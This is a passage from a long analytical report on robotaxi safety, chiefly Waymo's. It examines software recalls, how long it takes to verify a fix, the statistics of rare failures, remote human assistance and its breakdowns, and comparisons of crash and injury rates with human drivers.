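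This is right about school buses, but the miles driven before an upgrade still provide some evidence. The upgrade leaves much of a car's behavior unchanged, and a company can compare crash rates before and after it.

Cruise's articulated bus crash and the honking in Waymo's San Francisco lot were also unintended effects of software upgrades. Engineers guard against such effects with regression tests, which run new software through situations that the old version handled correctly. Waymo's tests surely included school buses. But if the simulated bus pulled in its arm after a few seconds, or nothing else was on the road, the ADS might never have determined that its own car was in the way.

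Releasing the software to a few cars first might not have caught the fault either. The whole fleet received about 1.7 citations a week for it, so a trial on 5% of the cars would have produced about one every 12 weeks.

Changing a car's priorities can create new problems, because somebody chose the old order for a reason. Suppose a Waymo is waiting for a school bus and an ambulance comes up behind it. A car that always stays put would block the ambulance. A human driver would check where the children were and perhaps edge onto the shoulder without passing the bus. The freeway fix could cause similar trouble, because an empty lane behind a row of cones may be the safest place to go if a truck ahead loses its load. Waymo told NHTSA that the software would "more appropriately prioritize" construction zones, which doesn't explain how it weighs such cases.

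### How long it takes to check a repair

Koopman asks how anyone can be confident the next time a company announces that something is fixed. Statistics provides part of the answer. If a fault causes incidents at random but at a steady average rate, the chance of seeing none in a period that would normally bring three is about 5%. A clean record therefore starts to be meaningful evidence of a fix after about three times the average gap between incidents.

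The usual gap between school bus citations was four days, so Waymo needed about 12 ordinary school days for a first indication of whether the November fix had worked. It filed the recall on December 10, more than three weeks after finishing the update. Austin officials had already reported further passes by around that date, but Waymo did not mention any in its filing.

It takes longer to tell whether a software update has fixed the freeway problem. The 13 entries into closed lanes in the spring happened on only three days. Cars running the same software past the same closure are not independent of one another, so it makes more sense to count bad days than cars. Three bad days in the roughly 27 weeks after freeway rides began is one every nine weeks. At that rate, there was about a 20% chance that no car would enter a closed lane in the 14 weeks between June 25 and October 1, even if the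 June update had achieved nothing. If none did, that is weak evidence that the update worked.

Road driving can't confirm within a reasonable time that a repair has fixed one of the rarest faults. Cruise estimated how rarely the fault behind the pedestrian dragging would cause a serious collision. At that rate, its cars would have had to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision to confirm the repair, far more than they had ever driven. A company in that position has to rely on simulation and on its reasoning about the design.

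### The arithmetic of the long tail

Even a perfect repair would cover only situations that some car had already met. The mathematician I. J. Good, building on wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing, published a simple way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new type. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations.

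Suppose, as an invented example, that an operator has logged 1,000 odd situations, and 120 of them are of types that appear only once. The estimate is that about 12% of the next odd situations (120 divided by 1,000) will be of new types. The reasoning is that if one entry were removed from the log at random, there would be a 12% chance of it being one of those 120, and so of a type new to somebody who had only the other 999.

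The estimate depends on what counts as a type. If "flooded road" is one type, the San Antonio creek and the Atlanta church parking lot belong together. If engineers sort more finely, each may appear only once, and the estimate goes up. Related incidents lower the estimate. The seven Bay Area entries on May 18 would count as a type seen seven times, though the fleet had in effect met it once. The method also assumes that future driving resembles past driving, which stops being true when the cars move to a city with snow. It doesn't predict whether a new type will be harmless or deadly.

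The number of types of oddity found on the road may grow more slowly than the miles driven, much as the number of different words in a text grows more slowly than its length, often roughly as a power of it. Suppose the number of types grows as the square root of the miles driven, starting with 100 types in the first million miles. After 100 million miles, the fleet would have encountered 1,000 types and would be finding new ones at a rate of 5 per million miles. After 400 million miles, it would have encountered 2,000, and the rate would have halved to 2.5 per million miles.

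The fleet may still meet more new types each week. If it drove 2 million miles a week at the first point and drives 6 million at the second, the number of new types it finds rises from 10 a week to 15. New types per week are proportional to weekly miles divided by the square root of total miles, so when total miles quadruple, the weekly number rises if weekly miles have more than doubled.

Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet to 20,000 cars, according to a headline that accompanies Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). If weekly mileage also quintupled, then under the square-root model the cars would meet new types faster than they do now until their total mileage reached 25 times today's, which would probably take more than five years. Throughout that period, reports of bizarre failures could be more frequent than they are now, even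 as each car got safer per mile.

The square root is an assumption, but an operator could test it on its own log. Under this kind of growth, the share of types seen only once equals the exponent. If 120 of 240 types have been seen only once, the exponent is one half, which is the square root, but if the total is 600, the exponent is one fifth. With an exponent of one fifth, quadrupling the miles would cut the rate of new types per mile by about two thirds instead of a half, and one-by-one repairs would have a better chance of keeping up.

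If the tail is longer, it is more useful to measure how often a car safely handles a type of situation that is new to it. At 15 new types a week, a fleet that handled 99% of them safely would mishandle one about every seven weeks, and a fleet that handled 99.9% safely would mishandle one about every 15 months. Fixing old types one by one raises that percentage only if the fixes also work in situations nobody has logged.

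## What the cars ask remote human assistants

A driverless car can send a person a question about an unclear scene, but the person may answer it wrongly. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo was heading east on an undivided road in Austin and came to a school bus picking up students on the westbound side. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

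Five human drivers passed the same bus, and there was no crash. Three went by in the lane next to it after the Waymo had stopped, a fourth passed on the eastbound side before the assistant answered, and a fifth followed the Waymo.

The car correctly stopped, but the assistant gave it the wrong answer. The NTSB was still investigating the cause when it published this account in March. The morning was clear, so poor visibility doesn't explain the answer. Perhaps the assistant saw other cars driving past and concluded that the signals were off.

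### From request to answer

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use remote assistance. Their replies are the fullest public description of it, though the companies had reason to play down how much their cars depend on people. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the assistants for the company's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Its assistants return to a pool after each request, and their next request may come from any car.

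The ADS requests help when it classifies a situation as ambiguous. Waymo wrote in its reply to Markey that this can happen even when the ADS could confidently proceed. Software passes the request to an available assistant who has qualified for that type of question. Some questions have little to do with driving, such as whether the cabin is clean. Others need a yes or no answer, as in Austin, and the more complex ones ask for a path around an obstacle.

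Other companies have the car propose a plan first. At Motional, the car stops, describes the situation and sends its plan. The assistant can approve it or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a jam at a pickup area. May Mobility's assistants can approve moves that the company has not cleared in advance.

Waymo reports that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the assistant needs to look at the scene. The signal typically takes 150 milliseconds each way between a car and an American center, and 250 milliseconds for the Philippines, where about half of the assistants work. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* treats the longer delay as a safety risk and cites research in which 300 milliseconds made remote driving dangerous, but Waymo's assistants don't steer the cars. A car at 25 mph travels less than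 four feet in the extra tenth of a second, and much farther while a person works out what is happening. Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, estimates that a person may need 45 seconds or a minute to understand a chaotic scene. Remote assistance is therefore no use against an imminent collision, and Waymo doesn't claim that it is.

Markey's office also asks whether the assistant in the Austin case lacked a US driver's license or saw outdated images. Neither explanation seems likely, because the assistant was in Michigan and the bus was standing still with its arms out the whole time.

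### Who decides

All seven companies told Markey that the ADS makes the final decision and can refuse bad advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to ride into it. This safeguard works best when the advice conflicts with something the sensors can measure. When a car asks whether a bus's signals are on, its own software has not determined the answer, so it has little basis for rejecting the one it gets.

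A case similar to Austin's happened in San Francisco in January 2024, when a Waymo drove through a red light on a remote assistant's incorrect command, according to Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, apparently in reaction to the car, though nobody reported an injury.

An ADS could treat an assistant's answer as evidence rather than as a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that assistants get this kind of question wrong 2% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. If the ADS estimates a 60% chance that the signals are active and the assistant answers no, the chance falls to about 3%. If the ADS started at 95%, the same answer leaves a 28% chance that the signals are active and children are about to cross, so the car should stay where it is and perhaps ask another assistant. Waymo has not published how its software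 weighs an answer, or what probability the car in Austin assigned to active signals before it asked.

The legal position is just as unclear. Koopman argues that a person who tells a car that a red light is green has made a driving decision, whatever the company calls the job. He would hold the company responsible for the car's negligent driving even when an assistant gave the bad advice. This seems right, because the company chooses the questions, trains the people who answer them and designs the software that accepts the answers. Blaming an assistant who had a few seconds to look at a screen would do little to prevent similar mistakes.

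### Waymo's and Tesla's arrangements

Waymo told Markey that its staff have never driven a car remotely on the road, so the agents who got Rachael Knudsen's Waymo out of a flooded parking lot in Atlanta presumably suggested a path for the automated driving system to reverse along. Waymo does have a tool that lets a specially trained employee prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

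Tesla goes further by letting its assistants change a car's path and nudge it forward or backward. As a last resort, they can also take direct control if the car is stopped or moving at no more than 2 mph, and then drive it at up to 10 mph. This could help when a car is stuck in front of a fire station, because nobody has to travel there to move it. But the delay matters more once a person is steering remotely. At 10 mph, a car moves more than four feet in 300 milliseconds, enough to reach somebody standing near the bumper. Tesla did not give Markey any figures for its delays.

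The companies also have to decide whether a car should wait for a person before moving after a collision. Waymo's letter describes an automated driving system designed to pull over with or without a human's confirmation, which sounds like what the Cruise car did on 5th Street. But in Santa Monica, a Waymo that hit a student, who reported minor injuries, braked to a stop in its lane and stayed there. An assistant in Novi called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb, according to the NTSB. That sequence is close to what Koopman proposed after the Cruise dragging.

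### How often the cars ask

The best figures on how often the cars get remote help are old and come from Cruise. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise's workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles and that the company had 1.5 operations workers per car (reproduced on the mailing list Nexa, 2023). Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that the mileage figure counted sessions the cars had initiated (Teslarati). Vogt said cars received assistance 2% to 4% of the time. According to Gizmodo, Cruise later told CNBC that a session typically occurred every four to five miles, and that the cars often opened one before it was certain that they needed help.

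These figures are reasonably consistent. At an average city speed of 10 mph, four to five miles takes 24 to 30 minutes, and 2% to 4% of that is roughly 30 to 70 seconds per session. Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*, so an assistant would have been busy 30% to 80% of the time. The figure of 1.5 workers per car must include many people who did other jobs.

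Nobody outside the companies can make the same calculation for today's cars, because all seven refused to give a rate when Markey asked how often assistants get involved. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests is immaterial, because the ADS resolves the "vast majority" before an assistant answers. It did say that requests per mile have fallen. May Mobility argued that comparing companies could mislead because they count sessions differently.

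Both arguments have some merit. A cleanliness check and a question about a red light should not count equally. Koopman adds that a company under pressure to report few requests may design its cars to ask too seldom. But companies could address both concerns by publishing rates for each type of request, along with definitions. Motional came closest, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, which the company attributes to better lane changes and avoidance. These figures are shares, so they don't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

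### What Waymo's staffing allows

Staffing gives a rough limit on how many questions people can answer. The 70 or so assistants that Waymo had on duty at any time in February 2026 each covered about 43 cars, more than twice as many as at Cruise, and the fleet drove more than four million miles a week. (Two weeks later the company declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors its ratio of assistants to cars.)

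Seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 42 million seconds of work a week. If they are busy half the time, they spend about 21 million seconds answering requests. The number of requests they answer in that time depends on how long each one takes.

| Time per request | Answers per week | Miles per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2.1 million | 2 |
| 30 seconds | 700,000 | 6 |
| 2 minutes | 176,000 | 23 |

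The middle row is probably the best guess, since 30 seconds is near the bottom of Cruise's range, and Waymo says its interactions last only seconds. It would mean nearly two answers per paid ride. But this rate is a ceiling calculated from assumptions. Some of the 70 people deal with collisions, police and tow trucks, and others may spend most of a shift waiting. The true rate could be one answer per 6 miles or one per 100.

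The ceiling also applies only to answers. The cars may send many more requests than people answer if the ADS resolves most of its questions before anyone replies. The estimate does show that Waymo's staffing doesn't rule out a rate close to Cruise's in 2023, so the small number of assistants doesn't by itself prove that the cars rarely need them.

### When help comes too slowly

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes request a confirmation check from a remote assistant, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested a check at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road for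 an answer.

City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but one car can stop many times. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Some cars blocked emergency vehicles, and one official call to Waymo's hotline for first responders was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

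Average demand doesn't seem to explain the backlog. If all 7,000 crossings had needed an answer, they would have produced an average of about 19 requests a minute over six hours. Seventy assistants can answer 140 requests a minute if each takes 30 seconds, or 35 if each takes two minutes. Waymo may have had fewer people on duty in December than in February, and they were also serving other cities. Still, it's more likely that requests came in bursts, took much longer than usual, or went to the wrong people.

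Requests pile up quickly once they arrive faster than assistants can answer them. If 160 arrive each minute and assistants can answer 140, then after an hour 1,200 requests are waiting and a new one takes more than eight minutes to reach a person. A car waiting in a junction also blocks other cars, some of which then need help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays longer. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in the images from that night. To free them, assistants have to answer the car at the front first, which is difficult if the software treats every request separately.

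Koopman told Fortune that the cars' problems during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The cars followed their design, and better staffing plans would have helped. But that design let a car stand in a traffic lane for minutes while it waited for permission to do something it could apparently do alone. Human drivers also jam junctions when the lights fail, but a hesitant driver can watch the others take turns and eventually go.

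Smith argues that what a car does while it waits also affects whether it counts as driverless. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a proper minimal risk condition, it is Level 4. If it just pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, Smith considers it closer to Level 3, at which the system drives but a person must be ready to take over on request.

Cruise had a smaller version of the problem on August 11, 2023, the day after California regulators voted to let it expand. About ten of its cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked its narrow streets for about 15 minutes. Cruise said crowds at a music festival several miles away had overloaded the wireless network and delayed its connection to the cars. More assistants would not have helped, because the messages were not getting through.

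The letters to Markey describe much better behavior than this. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo wrote that if its cars lose contact, they can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. A slow answer may be harder to handle than a lost connection, because the software has to decide when to stop waiting. In both San Francisco cases, cars stayed in the road when they should have been able to get out of the way without help.

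After the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It acknowledged that the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and no longer suited the size of its fleet. It also told the supervisors that it had set up a way to prioritize urgent problems. The outage information should prevent a repeat, but it would not help during an earthquake or when the phone network is overloaded. Koopman recommends having a way to bring in extra assistants quickly, and points out that more of them are needed if cars are designed to ask for help more readily out of caution.

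### Borrowed judgment or recognized uncertainty

Critics take these requests as evidence that the cars lack judgment and borrow it from people. Koopman lists questions that companies may hand to an assistant, depending on their design:

- what an ambiguous hand gesture means
- whose turn it is at a one-lane bridge
- whether a shape in the road is a person or an optical effect
- when to break a traffic rule to get around an obstruction
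- whether it is safe to move after a crash

Most of these questions call for practical or social commonsense. If cars regularly need people to answer them, those people deserve part of the credit for a good safety record. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a car is not really in autonomous mode while it "phones a friend."

In the cars' defense, asking for help requires the valuable ability to detect uncertainty. A new taxi driver who stops to ask a police officer which way to go is behaving sensibly. Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, defends the practice as a normal partnership between people and machines. Koopman's account lends this view some support, because he thinks many robotaxi incidents happen when a car does *not* detect that it should ask. For example, cars from two companies have now driven into wet concrete. A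 fleet that asked for help at every strange construction site would be annoying but safer.

The Austin case fits the second view better. The car stopped before sending its question, which was about the one fact that determined whether it had to wait. It relied on the assistant's eyesight more than their judgment. The wording doesn't prove much, though, because an engineer probably wrote the question in advance for all uncertain cases involving a school bus.

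The blackout is harder to interpret because Waymo did not say how many of the seven thousand crossings came after a person had answered. The number suggests competence, and that the checks were largely unnecessary, if most cars crossed without help, but it shows how much they depended on people if most crossed only after a person said yes.

Better records would settle much of this, especially a log of the answer the ADS would have given by itself, made before the assistant replies. Suppose a review of 1,000 driving questions found that the ADS would have been right on 970. At one question every 6 miles, the car would make 30 mistakes in 6,000 miles without help, or one every 200 miles. Such a system depends heavily on the assistants' judgment, even though it is right on 97% of the questions. At one question every 500 miles, the same accuracy would mean a mistake about every 17,000 miles.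 The companies' refusal to publish a rate matters because measuring this dependence requires both the rate and the accuracy.

Companies could also check whether the software's confidence is well calibrated. About 90% of the answers it gives a 90% probability should be right. If only 70% are, the car will proceed too often when it should ask. In the same review, companies should count the assistants' mistakes, because an assistant who is wrong more often than the ADS makes the car perform worse.

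None of this covers cases where a car should have requested help but didn't. To find them, a company would have to review its failures and report whether the car had requested help beforehand. Waymo could do this for the 24 cars that drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026. If most of them had requested help and were still waiting, the cars need faster help and a safer way to wait for it. If almost none had, then the ADS mistook a closed freeway for an open one without registering any uncertainty, and more assistants would not have helped.

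## Crash rates, and how to weigh them against rare bizarre failures

None of the 24 cars that drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026 is reported to have hurt anyone, so those mistakes don't add to Waymo's published injury counts. The same counts suggest that its cars have avoided hundreds of ordinary crashes. Weighing the mistakes against the avoided crashes depends first on how reliable the counts are.

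### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over the 271 million driverless miles to June 2026. Its cars had about 183, or 82% fewer. They had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers, a reduction of 95%. Waymo does this analysis itself, but it takes its crash counts from reports that NHTSA requires and publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

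The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its own mileage is still small. It weights the benchmark toward the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. Finally, it raises the human injury rate by nearly half, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%.

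Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so Waymo counts crashed vehicles for human drivers too. Official summaries often give crashes per mile instead, and comparing a fleet with those would make it look almost twice as bad as it is.

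The count includes crashes regardless of who was at fault or who was hurt, inside or outside the Waymo. Chance alone could easily move the count from 183 to anywhere between about 157 and 212, which corresponds to a reduction of 79% to 85%. This range excludes any error in the benchmark, which is probably the larger uncertainty. Waymo concedes that underreporting may differ from city to city.

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo described the method in two peer-reviewed papers. In the first, from 2024, they found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The mileage has since grown almost fortyfold, and the result has hardly changed. In the second, from 2025, they split the crashes by type, as the table does with the figures to June 2026.

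| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian hit | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles colliding side to side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist hit | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
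| Motorcyclist hit | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Intersections account for nearly half of the total reduction. Rear-end crashes fell least, and they make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. Usually the other driver runs into the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, and fault was mixed or unclear in only four.

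That review relied on Waymo's own accounts of the crashes, and company accounts can be misleading. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had an AI model read such accounts from all the driverless operators. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model concluded this from the accounts in only 7.

### Checks from outside the company

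The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, did the most thorough independent check, though it had to trust Waymo's mileage figures. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure, although the method did not correct for unreported human crashes.

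The results for individual cities agree less well. Waymo's best result for injury crashes is 90% fewer, in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there. That was their weakest result apart from Austin, where Waymo had driven barely half a million miles and had two crashes.

Geography is part of the explanation. Teoh and colleagues used human driving across the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense districts its cars serve. Waymo's benchmark injury rate for human drivers in San Francisco is about 3.6 times theirs, even before the correction for unreported crashes. Streetsblog (2026) also raises the possibility that the city's police records miss many minor crashes. More than half of the recorded human crashes there injured someone, compared with under a third in Phoenix.

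The choice of benchmark can change a result a great deal, but it is hard to find one that reverses it. Even if we deliberately choose a harsh comparison, between all of Waymo's injury crashes (0.67 per million miles) and the uncorrected rate that Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers (1.49), Waymo still has 55% fewer injury crashes per mile.

Insurance claims are a second measure, and they depend more on fault because people generally claim against the driver they blame. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of liability claims. In the larger, which covered 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with people driving recent cars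 with modern safety features, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference.

None of this applies to driverless cars in general. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in San Francisco, when Cruise was still operating, Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers, and Cruise's crashed significantly more often. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo is the only company that supplies the mileage needed to calculate crash rates.

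### Empty cars and low bars

A driverless car often has nobody inside to injure. About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. Jang tried to measure how much empty cars lower the share of crashes with injuries, using fairly serious crashes from all operators. Somebody was hurt in 66% of the crashes of human-driven vehicles and 28% of the crashes of driverless ones, but in 44% when the driverless car had people on board. Empty cars therefore explained about 42% of the gap between human-driven and driverless vehicles.

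If having somebody always on board would have raised Waymo's injury crashes in the same proportion, the 82% reduction would shrink to about 72%. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag goes off are also down by 82%. This is a good reply. Exposing fewer people to injury is also a benefit, as Teoh and colleagues note, unless the empty trips add too much traffic.

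Another objection, made by Streetsblog, is that the average human driver sets too low a bar. Teoh and colleagues agree that the benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo answers that it wants to measure the effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both sides have a point, because the right comparison depends on who is asking. Careful driving is the right benchmark for a careful driver deciding whether to take a Waymo, while the average driver is more relevant to a pedestrian, who has to deal with whoever is on the road.

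If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, the benefit might eventually appear in a city's totals. Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) reports that San Francisco had 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, while deaths rose from 26 to 27. (The article gives the rise in injuries as 2.6%, but it is 0.4%.) Waymo drove roughly 35 million miles in the Bay Area in 2025. If every one of them had replaced a mile of human driving, Waymo's own crash rates suggest that the region would have had about 135 fewer reported injury crashes, equal to about 5% of the city's annual injuries. Other trends could easily hide a change of that size, and Waymo replaced fewer miles of human driving than this assumes, because some riders would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home. The city's totals are therefore weak evidence against Waymo, though they do show that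 its cars have not yet transformed the city's road safety.

### Deaths

Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. Even if a fleet drove 271 million miles without one, its true rate could be as high as 1.1 per 100 million miles. This follows from the statistical rule of three, which says that a record with no events rules out only rates that would normally have produced more than three. Human drivers in the United States have had between 1.1 and 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), so the fleet's record would barely show that it was safer than the average human driver.

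The record is not perfect if fault is ignored, as it is in Waymo's other counts. At least three people have died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo:

- In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into vehicles waiting at a red light, including an empty Waymo. NBC Bay Area described this as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.
- In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot, and another car then hit the motorcycle, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*.
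- In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

On these accounts, the Waymo did not start any of the collisions. Two of them happened before the end of June 2026. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, 2.2 human-driven vehicles were in a fatal crash for every 100 million miles. At that rate, about six vehicles would have been in one over the distance Waymo had driven, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about 6% of the time. If the three known deaths are the only ones, Waymo would need to reach about 400 million miles without another for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test. The company agrees that it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately.

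If we count only the deaths that the driverless car caused, Waymo's number apparently falls to zero. But a fair comparison would also have to exclude deaths that the human driver didn't cause, which would lower the human rate.

Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulations are useful evidence about ordinary fatal crashes, but they don't measure deaths that only a driverless car would cause, because a human driver started every crash in the sample.

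### Harms that the crash counts leave out

On a rainy Saturday in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Understanding AI, the car stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it over the next two minutes. The fifth, an SUV, hit a pickup in the next lane, and the pickup broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the pickup complained of back pain.

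This crash is not in Waymo's comparison, which covers only surface streets and only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. The contact rule is fair in principle, because police data also leave out vehicles that nothing touched. But it favors any fleet whose typical mistake is stopping in a bad place, and Understanding AI concluded that most of Waymo's possible mistakes were of that kind.

Injury counts also omit how an injury happened. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a Waymo that was moving at 35 mph. The car braked hard but ran over the teenager's foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency crews lifted the car off. The foot was not broken. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars more reluctant to move after a collision because of the Cruise dragging. That reluctance would have protected the woman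 on 5th Street, but in Scottsdale it may have kept the car on the teenager's foot.

Like delayed ambulances, illegal passes of school buses don't appear in the crash figures unless somebody gets hit. The San Antonio flood is missing because the city is outside the five metropolitan areas that Waymo's comparison covers. Quartz (2026) reports the related criticism that the data come only from urban roads Waymo had already mapped. Waymo adds that its cities get no significant snow.

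### One quarter's benefits and failures

The second quarter of 2026 is a good period for weighing crash rates against odd failures, because it had an unusual number of those failures. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that at the end of March, Waymo put its total at 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. By the end of June the total was 841. If Waymo did not change its method, its cars avoided about 134 injury crashes in those three months, about ten of them serious or fatal.

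In the same three months, 13 Waymos drove into freeway construction zones, and at least four got caught in floods in San Antonio and Atlanta. Nobody reported an injury in any of these incidents. Even if all 17 had injured someone, the cars would have prevented about eight injury crashes for each one these failures caused. Nobody publishes a full list of odd failures, but harmful ones would have to be very numerous to cancel the benefit.

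Deaths are harder to weigh. Among human drivers, about one in ten crashes with a serious injury or worse is fatal, so the ten such crashes that Waymo avoided might have included one fatal crash. If a car entering a freeway construction zone had a 1 in 20 chance of killing a worker, thirteen entries would cause 0.65 deaths on average and cancel more than half of that benefit. If the chance were 1 in 500, they would cause about 0.03 deaths on average and cancel very little of it.

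The true chance that an entry injures somebody is unknown. By the rule of three, 24 entries without an injury rule out only a chance above about 1 in 8, and the evidence is weaker than that because the entries were not independent. A mistake that has hurt nobody can therefore still be a large part of the remaining danger.

### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica had just dropped off its passenger in front of an elementary school. The empty car turned onto a side street and drove at 17 mph past a line of five cars waiting in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car and hurried across the road, passing between that car and the SUV in front of it. The Waymo braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, got up and walked to the curb with minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped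 Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

According to Understanding AI, Waymo said that the car had slowed from 17 to 6 mph by the time it hit her, and that a human could not have braked as quickly. This is plausible, because a car braking hard slows that much in about 12 feet and 0.7 seconds. A driver at the same speed who reacted half a second later would have hit her at almost 17 mph, with about eight times the energy.

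The dispute is about whether the car should have been going 17 mph. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports that NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time. Police said the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and its crossing guard, but a line of cars outside a school in the morning is a good reason to expect that.

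A slightly lower speed would have mattered a great deal, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Braking that slows a car from 17 to 6 mph would stop a car going less than about 16 mph within the same distance. If the Waymo had been going 15 mph and had begun to brake at the same distance from the girl, it would have stopped just short of her.

Some parents would have crept past that line of cars, but many other drivers would have gone by at 20 or 25 mph and hit her much harder. The Waymo probably did better than a typical driver and worse than a careful one, which is also a reasonable reading of the crash statistics as a whole.

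### Whether an odd failure should count for more

After the IIHS study came out, Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), said people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video" (Smart Cities Dive). In the full statement, GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Adkins complains that people expect these cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

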